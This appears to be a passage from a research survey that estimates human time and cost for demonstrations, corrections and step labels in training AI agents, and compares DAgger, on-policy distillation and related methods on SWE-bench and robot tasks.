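Bit counts also don't show what the information is about. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) points out that bits are only a means to reward, so a designer has to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of particular ones. According to *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher's token scores measure the teacher's preferences, which may not match what helps the student succeed.

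Suppose a teacher always fixes a certain bug by rewriting a function, but the student can only start the rewrite, never finish it. The teacher's scores would encourage the student to start rewriting, even if it could pass the tests with a simple workaround. The pass/fail results of a dozen failed rewrites carry at most 12 bits, but they would show the student that rewriting doesn't work for it.

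## Human time per label and ways to ask for less

To convert a bound on labels or attempts into hours of human work, we need to know how long a person spends on each one. Few projects publish this figure. Some of those that do count only the minutes an expert spends at the keyboard, while others also count task design and several rounds of review.

### Demonstrations

The shortest recent figure for a computer task is about three minutes of human time per demonstration. For *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), two people recorded 312 demonstrations on their own computers within a day. They could discard a bad recording or rewrite the task description to match what they had done, so nobody had to review the results.

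For *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 22,000 demonstrations averaging 18.6 steps each. According to *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026), this took 634 annotators and six months.

Other projects report far more than three minutes per demonstration. In *UI-Vision* (2025), each task took 60 to 90 minutes from creation to the final quality check. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), each task took four hours to design and record, and another 3.15 hours to review.

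*AgentHorizon* took about 6,000 hours of work, or three years full-time for one person. Its 850 recordings last only 166 hours in total, or about 12 minutes each, so most of the time went into work other than recording. The tasks were hard to design because they are long, with a median of 121 steps, and come in pairs that differ in one requirement. Even so, reviewers could not resolve their doubts about 327 of the recordings and excluded them as examples of a correct solution.

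### Scores, step labels and comparisons

Scoring an attempt can take longer than the attempt itself. For *AgentHorizon*, a first general review of a recording took 1.7 hours. Reviewers also checked each recording against the other instruction in its pair and noted what kind of mistake it would be under that instruction. This check took 15 minutes on average, even though the designers had built each pair around a known difference.

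Language models judge the same recordings for much less money. At $20 an hour, 15 minutes of a person's time costs $5. Lù and colleagues paid about $0.40 per recording for GPT-5.5, the most accurate judge they tested. On the harder cases, GPT-5.5 accepted 10% of the wrong recordings and rejected 28% of the correct ones.

Finding the step where an attempt went wrong takes a person longer still. *MAADBench* (2026) compares several data sets in which people located errors in the records of AI agents. For one, Who&When, three experts spent a combined 84.3 hours on 184 attempts, or about 27 minutes per attempt. For another, TRAIL, one person spent an average of 35 minutes on each attempt, and 40 minutes for software tasks. Four others then checked the result for 20 minutes each. The total is 115 minutes per attempt, or about $38 at $20 an hour.

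Quality control adds to the work of collecting step labels. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 mathematics solutions, about 11 per solution, but trained on only about three quarters of them, leaving out those used for quality checks and those that a labeller could not complete. Labellers also had to pass a 30-question test before doing most of the work. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes human step labels as particularly expensive and notes that annotators often disagree about them.

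The best-known timing for comparisons is much shorter, but it comes from clips that lasted only one to two seconds. In the experiments for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), contractors took three to five seconds to compare two of these clips, and a whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. These figures are weak evidence of how long it takes to compare attempts with 121 steps.

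### Paying once for a checker

A person who scores attempts by hand must repeat the work for each one. A test suite or simulated workplace takes longer to build but can then score any number of attempts.

*AgentSynth* (2025) estimates how long this one-off work took for several benchmarks. TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, took 3,000 hours for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours per task. Another benchmark with 412 tasks took about 4.4 hours per task. These figures include designing both the tasks and the checks.

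If a person needs 15 minutes to score an attempt, a task that takes 4.4 hours to build saves time after 18 attempts, and one that takes 17 hours saves time after 68. Reinforcement learning often uses more attempts per task than this. The Thinking Machines experiment in the previous section used 32 attempts per problem. A project that needs only a few attempts per task may do better with human reviewers.

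Some environments can score every step without human labelling. *MAADBench* places a team of language models in a simulated escape room. In one room, an agent must find a genuine clue, run two short programs written on it, and add the result to the reading on a thermometer. The program that creates the room also creates the right answers, so it can mark each action. This works only if the designer can specify the right answer to every step in advance, which is rarely possible when an agent fixes an unfamiliar bug.

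There are also intermediate options. For Silent Failures, a data set described in *MAADBench*, an expert wrote down the expected course of action once for each prompt. Software then applied that answer to every attempt at the prompt, so the expert had to cover 637 prompts instead of 5,169 attempts.

Language models can do more of the human work, which replaces labour costs with computing costs. *AgentSynth* generates tasks and 50-step trajectories for about $0.60 each. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* prepares an agent for a new application without human demonstrations, using about $38 of paid model access and 47 hours on three high-end graphics processors. For *ComputerSD* (2026), the model Kimi K3 judged 34,188 steps and wrote advice on what to do instead, which would take a person about 570 hours at a minute per step. The savings are real only if the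 models' judgements are good enough, since a learner can exploit systematic errors in its scores.

### When a correction takes longer than a demonstrated step

Li and Zhang only assumed values for C, the cost of a correction relative to a demonstrated action.

An expert who corrects someone else's attempt first has to work out what has happened so far and what comes next, which an expert demonstrating the task already knows. In one *AgentHorizon* recording of 115 steps, the task is to make a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon. In later steps, the person recolors the shape and exports the file correctly. A reviewer who sees only the last few steps could easily miss the mistake, and correcting the last step would not fix it.

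In *CUADebug* (2026), six researchers handled such cases. They first confirmed how each attempt had failed, then traced the failure back to the earliest step that caused it. For that step, they recorded evidence, a correction and their confidence.

Corrections made afterwards are also more prone to error, because the expert doesn't see their effects. A driver who turns the wheel too little sees the car drift and turns it further. Someone who labels a still image of the road has to guess the right angle without that feedback.

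No study here measures C directly, but we can estimate it by combining figures from different projects. The recordings Lù and colleagues collected last about 12 minutes each and have a median of 121 steps, so a demonstrated step takes about six seconds. For corrections, *Memento No More* (2025) reports that an expert takes five minutes to read a failed attempt and find the mistake, and two minutes to write a hint about it.

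| How the expert corrects | Estimated C |
|---|---|
| Reads a whole attempt and corrects one step | 70 |
| Reads a whole attempt and corrects ten steps, at six seconds each | 6 |
| Watches live and is in control for a tenth of the time | 10 |
| Watches live and is in control for half of the time | 2 |

The last two rows follow from arithmetic alone. If an expert watches for ten minutes and takes over for one, each minute of corrections takes ten minutes of the expert's time. In the running example with μ = 0.05, corrections save effort only if C is below 20. Reading a whole attempt to correct one step would therefore cancel the entire saving, while correcting ten steps per attempt would keep part of it. Li and Zhang likewise suggest that correcting a short stretch may take less effort than labelling each of its states separately.

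A second estimate comes from *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025), where people marked which earlier moments a demonstrated action depended on. In one simulated task, each demonstration took 50 seconds to record and 127 seconds to label. In another, it took 13 seconds to record and 36 to label. Like labeling corrected actions, this required someone to go back over a finished attempt, and it took 2.5 to 2.8 times as long as recording.

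Slow labels can still save time overall. In the first of these tasks, the learner succeeded every time after 4,000 demonstrations if people annotated 400 of them, but needed 16,000 without annotations. At the measured speeds, the 4,000 demonstrations and their annotations would take about 70 hours, compared with about 220 hours for the 16,000 unannotated demonstrations.

An expert can also write a correction that applies to many attempts. In *Memento No More*, the expert writes a hint for avoiding a mistake and a prompt that helps a language model find the same mistake elsewhere. Reading the failed attempt, then writing and checking the hint and prompt, takes about 19 minutes per mistake. The 24 hints for a set of office tasks took 7.6 hours. The expert's time depends much more on how many kinds of mistake the agent makes than on how often it makes them.

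### Letting the person decide when to step in

The simplest way to reduce the number of corrections is to have an expert watch the agent and take over when something goes wrong, a method called human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger). The expert has followed the attempt from the start, so they don't have to reconstruct what happened, and they see the effect of each corrective action.

The drawback is that the expert has to watch all the time, even as the agent improves and needs fewer corrections, so each correction takes more of the expert's time. If the agent needs help in 1% of its steps, C is about 100. The expert can also miss mistakes that aren't obvious. A robot arm about to drop a cup is easy to notice, but a software agent editing an outdated copy of a file may seem to be making good progress.

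### Letting the learner ask

Experts could save much of this time if the learner asked for help only when it needed it. The learner can do this without any risk in an ideal case, where the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the learner starts with a list of policies that includes the expert's. The learner removes every policy that contradicts a label, and asks the expert only in states where the remaining policies disagree. Where they all agree, they also agree with the expert, so a label would teach the learner nothing.

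For example, suppose a car should brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, and that distance is all the learner has to learn. Once it has seen the expert brake at 20 metres and drive on at 80, it needs to ask only about distances in between, and each answer narrows that range. If obstacles appear at random distances up to 100 metres and the right threshold is 50, the learner asks about only 14 of the first 1,000 obstacles on average, while DAgger would ask about all 1,000.

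This approach is called *selective sampling*. Sekhari and colleagues proved guarantees for a version in which the expert sometimes gives wrong answers. Their bound on the number of questions depends on the eluder dimension, as does the bound on comparisons in an earlier section.

A learner that uses a neural network cannot list every policy that fits its data, so EnsembleDAgger trains several networks and asks for help when they disagree. ThriftyDAgger also estimates how risky the situation is, and adjusts its thresholds to ask at a target rate. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) points out that if an expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the networks may continue to disagree after hundreds of examples, and the learner asks for labels it doesn't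 need.

Their own method, CRSAIL, asks about states that are unlike any the expert has labelled:

1. The learner trains a first policy on demonstrations and makes some attempts without any help.
2. For each state it visits, it measures the distance to the fifth-nearest state in the expert's data. A large distance means that the state is unfamiliar.
3. It sets a threshold that a chosen share of these distances exceed, such as 93%.
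4. After each later attempt, it asks the expert about every state beyond the threshold, adds the answers to its data and retrains.

The learner asks about almost every state at first. As the expert's data cover more states, fewer lie beyond the threshold and the questions become rare.

Setting the threshold from a ranking of earlier distances is an example of *conformal prediction*. It would guarantee how often the learner asks questions if new states came from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not strictly apply, because the learner's policy changes during training. They did not test human experts either, and used trained networks to supply the labels.

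The tests used three simulated robots: a cart that balances a double pendulum, an arm that pushes an object to a target, and a one-legged hopper. Each method had 25 training runs per robot. The table shows each method's total labels as a share of DAgger's, and the number of runs that reached at least 95% of the expert's reward.

| Method | Pendulum | Pusher | Hopper | Successful runs (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
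| DAgger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 10% | 54% | 86% | 72 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 10% | 65% | 28% | 61 |
| CRSAIL | 3% | 28% | 37% | 74 |

These totals overstate the savings, because DAgger kept requesting labels long after its policy was good enough. On the pusher, DAgger first reached the expert's level after about 490 labels and CRSAIL after about 220, averaged over the different amounts of initial data, which is a saving of 55% instead of 72%. The saving falls from 63% to 37% on the hopper and is still about 90% on the pendulum.

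Fewer labels also do not always mean less work. CRSAIL asks for labels after the attempt ends, so nobody has to watch, but the expert has to label scattered states without having seen how the learner reached them. On the pusher task, using 72% fewer labels saves no time if each label takes 3.5 times as long as it would with DAgger.

### When the learner is confidently wrong

A learner that asks for labels only when it is unsure never asks about its confident mistakes. Suppose a software agent has seen only projects with the settings file in the main folder, but in a new project the file there is an outdated copy. If the agent measures its uncertainty by how much five networks trained on the same demonstrations disagree, all five may choose to edit the outdated copy. The agent then asks no questions and repeats the mistake in every attempt. The guarantee for selective sampling doesn't help,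 because it requires the expert's policy to be among the policies the learner is considering.

Something similar may have happened to ThriftyDAgger on the pusher. With 1,000 or 2,000 initial examples, all its runs reached the expert's level. With 20,000, only one in five did, although the number of questions was about the same. One possible explanation is that networks trained on more of the same data agree more often, including in states where they are all wrong, but Firouzkouhi and colleagues did not test this.

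CRSAIL avoids part of the problem because it can ask about an unfamiliar state even when the learner is confident. But it needs a measure of distance that reflects what matters for the task. The outdated settings file may differ from the current one by a single date, so the state would look familiar. The method also did less well on the hopper, where the expert usually fell after a few hops, so being close to the expert's states was a poor sign that the learner was safe.

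A simple precaution is to have the expert label some randomly chosen states. If the learner makes the same mistake once in every attempt and the expert checks a random 5% of its steps, the expert will find the mistake after 20 attempts on average. STAGGER, which labels one random step per attempt, would need about 100 attempts if each had 100 steps. Random checks use many labels on states the learner already handles well, but they do not depend on its ability to identify its own weaknesses.

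### A robot trained with demonstrations, corrections and scores

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations, corrections and rewards to train a model that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles cardboard boxes (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*). The model receives camera images and a written instruction, and controls two robot arms.

The model learned from demonstrations first, starting with tens of thousands of hours covering many tasks and robots, and then from demonstrations of the task it would perform. For T-shirts and shorts, these alone brought the success rate close to the maximum, but the robot was slow.

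The robot then practised. A person recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an expert watched and took over to prevent or repair mistakes. A second network learned from these outcomes to predict how many steps remained until the task was complete. Suppose it predicts 500 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 430 instead of 450. The robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction, so its action was better than expected.

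During training, actions with large enough gains were labeled "positive" and the others "negative", except that corrections were always labeled "positive". The model learned from all the actions. When it later performed the task, the researchers gave it the "positive" label so that it would choose better actions. A single verdict on each attempt was thus enough to label every step without extra human labels.

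Practice more than doubled the number of successful espressos and varied laundry items per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. The espresso training used 414 attempts without help and 429 with corrections. Amin and colleagues did not train a version without the corrections, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each kind of feedback.

The T-shirt task is clearer evidence, because the robot practised it with scores alone. After two rounds of 300 attempts, it folded about 50% more items per hour. The researchers found it hard to correct the robot on this task once it was nearly as fast as the human expert. In general, they expect corrections to fix large mistakes and scores to improve details such as speed. Taking over disrupts an attempt, and even experts do it inconsistently.

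In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this success came from scores alone, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections, so this test can't separate the effect of scores from that of corrections either.

Box assembly needed more data, with 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections in each round. Boxes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original level after the second.

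The paper does not report human hours, but its tests allow ten minutes per box. If the training attempts took that long, an expert would have spent 60 hours per round watching and correcting the robot. The other 600 attempts would have taken 100 hours of robot time, and people still had to judge the results and prepare the robot for each new attempt.

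## Experiments with language-model agents

Recent experiments compare several kinds of feedback on agents that fix software bugs over dozens of steps. A small student model usually learns from a stronger teacher, as in on-policy distillation. The most common benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 issues from real software projects. An agent resolves an issue if its patch passes tests the agent has not seen.

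Feedback on the student's own attempts usually does better than demonstrations in these experiments, though often by only a few percentage points.

### Letting the teacher finish the attempt

The takeovers described in the first section come from a method that Lauffer and colleagues call on-policy expert corrections. It works as follows:

1. The student starts a task.
2. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the teacher takes over and works until the attempt ends. It sees the whole history, rewritten in its own format, but gets no hint that another model wrote the earlier turns.
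3. The researchers discard attempts that fail the tests, as well as those that the student finished before the takeover.
4. The student trains on the remaining attempts, but learns to predict only the teacher's turns. Its own turns are masked, so they stay in the history but do not count towards the training loss.

Here the teacher completes the task, so the tests can check the result. They could not check the single action that a teacher gives in each state under DAgger.

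One student with 32 billion parameters learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It resolved 39.0% of the issues when trained on 961 takeovers and 961 full demonstrations, compared with 34.4% when trained on about 2,000 demonstrations and no takeovers. The difference is 23 issues, a relative gain of 13%. For a student with 7 billion parameters, the relative gain was 14%.

These comparisons count attempts, so they don't account for how many turns the teacher takes in each one. A takeover may need fewer teacher turns than a full demonstration, but the teacher still has to fix the whole bug if the student has made no progress.

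Lauffer and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data because early tests showed that the mixture worked better than either kind alone, as Li and Zhang found with simulated robots. They also compared early and late takeovers. Students resolved 31.0% of issues after training on takeovers in the first seven turns, and 32.6% after training on takeovers from turn 16 onwards. The difference is only eight issues, which is weak evidence that later takeovers are better.

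### Training on the student's own successes

Training each student to copy its own attempts that passed the tests, without a teacher, barely changed the 7-billion-parameter student and made the larger one much worse.

The larger student resolved 31.2% of issues before this training and 40.0% after training on the best mixture of takeovers and demonstrations. When Lauffer and colleagues removed the masking, so that the student also learned to predict its own turns, it resolved only 31.8%, even though every attempt in the data had passed the tests. Masking made no difference for the smaller student.

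One reason may be that a passing patch doesn't mean every step was useful. An agent can read the same file repeatedly and still fix an easy bug, and behavior cloning then reinforces the pointless reading as strongly as the fix. The researchers therefore removed any attempt that repeated an identical action three times in a row or used a file-reading command at least 20 times in a row. For the larger student, this filter removed only 45 attempts, or 3.6% of the data. Leaving them in lowered the student's score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

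### How far the student drifts

To measure how much a cloned student's attempts differ from its teacher's, Lauffer and colleagues had each model try to fix the same ten bugs 50 times. They used another network to convert the history at every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, then compared the averages and spreads of these lists.

The distance between student and teacher fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly. Two random groups of the teacher's own attempts stayed close together throughout. The students drifted even though they had already learned from this teacher's demonstrations through cloning.

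However, the measurement does not show that one error causes the next. A history contains every earlier turn, so a single difference at turn 5 is still there at turn 50. The student may also have taken a different route that works equally well.

A measure based on actions avoids part of this problem. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, let students make their own attempts and calculated how differently the teacher would have acted in the same states. They measured this gap by the average token score from on-policy distillation with its sign reversed, so zero means the two models agree. For a student trained on demonstrations, the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. For a student trained with corrections, it stayed near 0.10.

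Drift can affect the teacher too. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how confident a teacher was after taking over from a student. The teacher's average confidence in its preferred token was below 90% in 35% of the first three turns after the takeover, compared with 26% of all turns after it. A teacher model that has rarely seen histories as muddled as the student's may give worse advice where the student most needs it, whereas the theory of corrections assumes that the expert knows what to do in every state the learner reaches.

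### Labelling every turn

Li and colleagues tested a version of DAgger in which a random draw before each turn decides whether the student or the teacher model acts. Whichever model acts, the teacher provides the action it would take in that state, and the student trains on these labels.

The teacher took every turn in the first of five rounds, so that round produced ordinary demonstrations. The teacher then took 80% of the turns in the second round and 60% in the last three. Even at the end, the student took only 40% of the turns, although it has to take all of them when it works alone.

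The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. The researchers also tried a variant in which the student starts and the teacher finishes, as in the takeovers above. GRPO, the outcome-reward method, learns by comparing a group of attempts at the same task. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified, leaving out 34 issues the researchers could not set up.

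| Training | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Outcome rewards | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger variant | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The DAgger variant beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points with the smaller student, or 18 issues out of 466. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the gap between two equally good methods would typically vary by about 2.8 points by chance. The smaller student's result is therefore not conclusive by itself. But the DAgger variant had a similar lead of 3.6 points with the larger student, and it also came first for both students on 100 other tasks.

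Much of the improvement came from learning to submit a patch at all. The untrained smaller student submitted one for 52% of issues, and about 21% of its patches worked. After training on demonstrations, it submitted one for 98% of issues, but the share of its patches that worked rose only to 23%. The DAgger variant raised this share to 28%, so it did more to improve patch quality.

Li and colleagues also compare what each method requires. The following table is adapted from theirs.

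| Method | Uses states the student reaches | Feedback on every turn | Suits a student that usually fails | What the teacher must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | No | Yes | Yes | Actions |
| Outcome rewards | Yes | No | No | Nothing |
| On-policy distillation | Yes | Yes | No | Token probabilities |
| DAgger variant | Partly | Yes | Yes | Actions |

The last column matters because many companies sell access to a model's answers but not to its token probabilities. A developer can collect demonstrations or corrections from such a model but cannot use it for on-policy distillation.

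The column on students that usually fail helps explain why outcome rewards did poorly. On the 100 other tasks, the untrained smaller student succeeded 5% of the time. At that rate, about two in three groups of eight attempts at a task contain no successes, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. The researchers trained on moderately difficult tasks to reduce this problem, but the students still hardly improved.

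On-policy distillation has a milder form of the same weakness, because the teacher does much of its scoring on attempts that have already gone wrong. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller student resolved 13 of 100 issues when trained with distillation and 20 when trained with the DAgger variant.

### Unequal training sets

The training sets in this comparison differ in size and quality. For demonstrations, the teacher attempted each of 2,338 tasks once, and the student trained on the 684 attempts that passed the tests. For distillation and the DAgger variant, Li and colleagues collected five batches of 512 attempts and kept every attempt that ended in a valid patch, even if it failed the tests. Training with outcome rewards used only 293 tasks, with eight attempts per task in each of three passes, or about 7,000 attempts in total.

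The teacher made 2,338 full attempts to produce demonstrations but failed 71% of the tasks, which left the cloned student only 684 attempts to train on. The DAgger student could train on up to 2,560 attempts, in which the teacher labelled every turn. The teacher's workload was therefore similar for both methods.

A further test with the smaller student used the same number of training samples for both methods. On a subset of 100 issues, the student trained on demonstrations peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while the one trained with the DAgger variant kept improving and reached 26%. The DAgger variant's advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from more data.

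### Stronger students

Demonstrations helped Li and colleagues' students partly because the students were so weak at first. Demonstrations can make an already competent student worse. In *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter student initially resolved 57.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Demonstrations from a 27-billion-parameter teacher lowered this to 54.8%.

These demonstrations included the teacher's failures. The researchers kept the failures so that every method used the same rule for selecting data, and they expect that removing them would recover part of the loss. Hou and colleagues removed failures when they trained the same student on demonstrations from a similar teacher, and the student improved slightly. The next table compares the two sets of results. The starting scores differ because the studies used different agent software and settings, so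 only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Training | He and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 53.2% |
| Demonstrations, including failures | 54.8% | not tested |
| Demonstrations, successes only | not tested | 54.7% |
| Outcome rewards | 59.2% | not tested |
| On-policy distillation | 60.5–61.7% | 56.3–57.7% |

On-policy distillation did best in both studies, but the student still did worse than the teacher. Hou and colleagues' teacher resolved 67.2% of the issues, so distillation closed at most about a third of the gap between them.

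DAgger and on-policy distillation normally collect new attempts as the student improves, which takes a lot of computation. He et al. tested whether this was necessary by collecting attempts only once, from the untrained student, and saving the teacher's scores for them. On another set of training tasks, this reduced the computation from 1,024 to 416 GPU-hours. With saved attempts instead of new ones, the student's score was higher on SWE-bench Verified (63.7% versus 61.3%) but lower on the harder SWE-bench Pro (36.5% versus 38.7%). Saved attempts were about as useful as new ones, perhaps because the student's behavior changed little during training.

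Who made the attempts matters more. When Hou and colleagues used saved histories from the teacher's attempts, the student resolved only 53.7% of issues, about the same as with no training. The student chose new actions and the teacher scored them, but the student never practised in situations created by its own earlier mistakes. Having the student start 10% of the saved attempts before the teacher took over raised the result to 55.1%. When they also ignored the scores where the teacher was least confident, the result rose to 57.1%, which suggests that the teacher's uncertainty after a takeover affects training.

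He and colleagues also trained a much larger student, GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters. Distillation raised its score by only 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but by 3.4 points on a test with several programming languages. One version of the method compared the student's and teacher's probabilities only for the tokens the student rated most likely. It failed completely, and the student began to repeat itself even though the training loss kept falling. He and colleagues suggest that the loss pushed probability towards tokens that the teacher never scored. A version that scored only the token the student had actually written remained stable.

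### Correcting only the earliest mistake

A teacher can do less work by correcting one turn and returning control to the student. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed such a method, SCoRe, and tested it on mathematics problems and questions that require web searches, not on software.

The student first learns the basics from demonstrations. It then attempts a new task, and a teacher that knows the correct answer reads the whole attempt. If the answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest wrong step and replaces only that step. The student continues from there, and the teacher can correct it again if it makes another mistake. An attempt is added to the training data only if it ends with the right answer, which removes many bad corrections. Most tasks needed at most one correction.

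In the next stage, the student practises with rewards, starting just before its original mistake instead of at the beginning of the task. It gets the largest reward for a correct final answer, and a smaller one if it only matches the teacher's correction or at least avoids the original mistake.

With a 7-billion-parameter student and a 72-billion-parameter teacher, the average scores on eight tests were as follows.

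| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 43.0 |
| Corrected attempts | 46.1 |
| Demonstrations, then outcome rewards | 48.2 |
| Corrected attempts, then practice from the mistake | 52.3 |
| The teacher itself | 51.1 |

The corrections were more useful for choosing where to practise than as examples to copy. Increasing the number of corrected attempts from 5,000 to 10,000 had no clear benefit, while practice with rewards improved the results considerably. Starting every practice attempt at the beginning of the task lowered the final average from 52.3 to 48.4.

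Lyu and colleagues also tried treating each correction as a comparison in which the teacher's step was better than the student's. This worked only slightly better than copying the corrections. They suggest that learning from comparisons requires several alternatives at each point, whereas their data had only one pair per mistake.

On four other tests involving web searches, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 30.5 with SCoRe, 25.5 with step rewards and 24.2 with on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation used a different teacher because it works best when the teacher and student belong to the same model family.

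SCoRe's student trains on its own turns as well as the teacher's corrections. Lauffer and colleagues found that including the student's own turns harmed their larger student. The two results may differ because SCoRe's attempts had at most eight steps and the teacher had looked for mistakes in them, while a passing software attempt can contain dozens of wasted turns that no one has checked.

Because the attempts are short, SCoRe also provides limited evidence about long tasks. Lyu and colleagues prove that the loss from errors grows in proportion to H with their method, compared with H² for cloning. Like Ross and Bagnell's theorem, this proof assumes a fixed error rate per step, so it does not show how many corrections the student needs to reach that rate.

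### Which turns to label

Labelling one turn of a long attempt can be as useful as labelling all of them. Hou and colleagues compared two versions of on-policy distillation using the same number of attempts, which averaged 85 turns each. Training on every turn gave a score of 56.3%, and training on one random turn per attempt gave 57.7%. Across two model families and a second kind of task, training on one turn scored between 0.1 points lower and 1.6 points higher than training on every turn.

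This agrees with Li and Zhang's guarantee for STAGGER, which also uses one random label per attempt. But the experiment used a different kind of label and a neural network that the guarantee does not cover.

Choosing the turns carefully can help further. Hou and colleagues had the teacher review its own saved attempts and select the 40% of turns that had mattered most in each. Training on these turns gave a score of 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for a random 40%, 53.7% for every turn, and 53.9% for a selection that favored early turns. The important turns included corrections and checks late in an attempt, and their value often became clear only from what happened afterwards.

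The full method combined this selection with attempts the student had started, and ignored scores where the teacher was unsure. It reached 59.5%, the highest score of any student in the study, and took 3.0 hours, compared with 5.5 hours for a version of on-policy distillation that collected new attempts while the student trained.

It is harder to choose a useful turn without knowing how the attempt ends. *Dense Is Not Enough* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an obvious choice, the turn where student and teacher disagree most. The experiment returned a student to the same state twice and let it continue for three turns, once with a one-sentence hint from the teacher and once without. The hint brought no improvement in 37% of 286 such tests. Only a third of attempts had their largest disagreement at the turn where a hint helped most.

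The experiments measured improvement by how likely the teacher would have been to act as the student did, so a hint could have helped the student succeed without counting as useful. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about methods that request labels wherever the student seems most mistaken, because a student may disagree strongly about something unimportant or be unable to act on good advice.

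Sun and colleagues built a training method that uses a hint only if it passes this test. On simulated household tasks, it raised the success rate of a student with 1.7 billion parameters to 47.9%, from 36.4% with ordinary distillation. For a student with 4 billion parameters, the rate rose from 42.8% to 52.4%. The method also lengthened the attempts gradually as the student improved, and lengthening them on a fixed schedule instead removed part of the gain. On simulated science experiments, the smaller student completed more tasks, but its average score, which gives credit for partial progress, fell from 42.1 to 35.8.

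### Replacing the teacher with a person

The teachers in these experiments are language models, so their labels take little effort to produce. When He and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter student on saved attempts, the teacher's scoring used 48 of the 416 GPU-hours. The studies compare methods using equal numbers of attempts or training samples, or equal computation. The methods' ranking could change if the studies compared them using equal hours of a person's time.

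A person could not replace the teacher in on-policy distillation, because no one can give a probability for every token. The other methods only need actions from the teacher, and Lauffer and colleagues suggest that theirs could be extended to use human experts.

Speeds from the previous section give a rough estimate of the time needed for takeovers. If a demonstrated step takes six seconds, a 40-step demonstration takes four minutes. Suppose that for each takeover, a person needs five minutes to read what the student has done, then four minutes to finish the task. The 961 takeovers and 961 demonstrations would take about 208 hours, enough time to record about 3,100 demonstrations instead.

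Lauffer and colleagues' results allow a close version of this comparison. Training on 3,000 demonstrations gave a score of 36.0%, compared with 39.0% for the mixture. Takeovers could therefore still be worthwhile at these speeds. Most bugs take a person far longer than four minutes to fix, so reading would take up a smaller share of the total time. But the estimate assumes that a person's takeovers would be as useful as Claude's and would always succeed.

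Labelling every turn would take much longer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 2,560 attempts of 40 turns each would require about 100,000 labels, which would take 170 hours at six seconds per label or 1,700 hours at a minute per label. Demonstrations from a skilled programmer might also compare better, because the programmer would probably fail fewer tasks than the teacher, which failed 71%.

Correcting only the earliest mistake is easy for a model but could be especially slow for a person. SCoRe's teacher used roughly 800 to 1,300 tokens per correction on tasks that needed only one correction. In one data set from the previous section, people took about 27 minutes to locate the error in an agent's attempt. At that speed, checking the roughly 10,000 attempts in SCoRe's first round of corrections would take about 4,500 hours, although SCoRe's attempts were short and should be faster to check.

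A developer training the strongest available model has no stronger model to use as its teacher. One alternative is to use a similar model as the teacher and give it extra help. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *OPRD* that coding agents often fail to act on information already in their history. They gave the teacher and student the same initial training, then trained the student on its own attempts with guidance from the teacher, which saw reminders that the student did not. The trained student resolved 11.3 percentage points more tasks than the original 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three software tests. That gain includes the effect of the initial training, so it doesn't show how much the reminders contributed.

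## Which feedback keeps up with longer tasks

The time estimates in the previous section were for tasks that a person finishes in minutes, but agents now complete much longer ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. If this continues, time horizons will reach 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work, by late 2027.

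### The labour behind longer tasks

A demonstration takes as long as the task, so 1,000 demonstrations of 27-hour tasks take 27,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. A year later, 1,000 demonstrations at the new horizon would take 150 years. Evaluators already have this problem. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At that rate, the 1,000 demonstrations of 27-hour tasks would cost more than $8 million.

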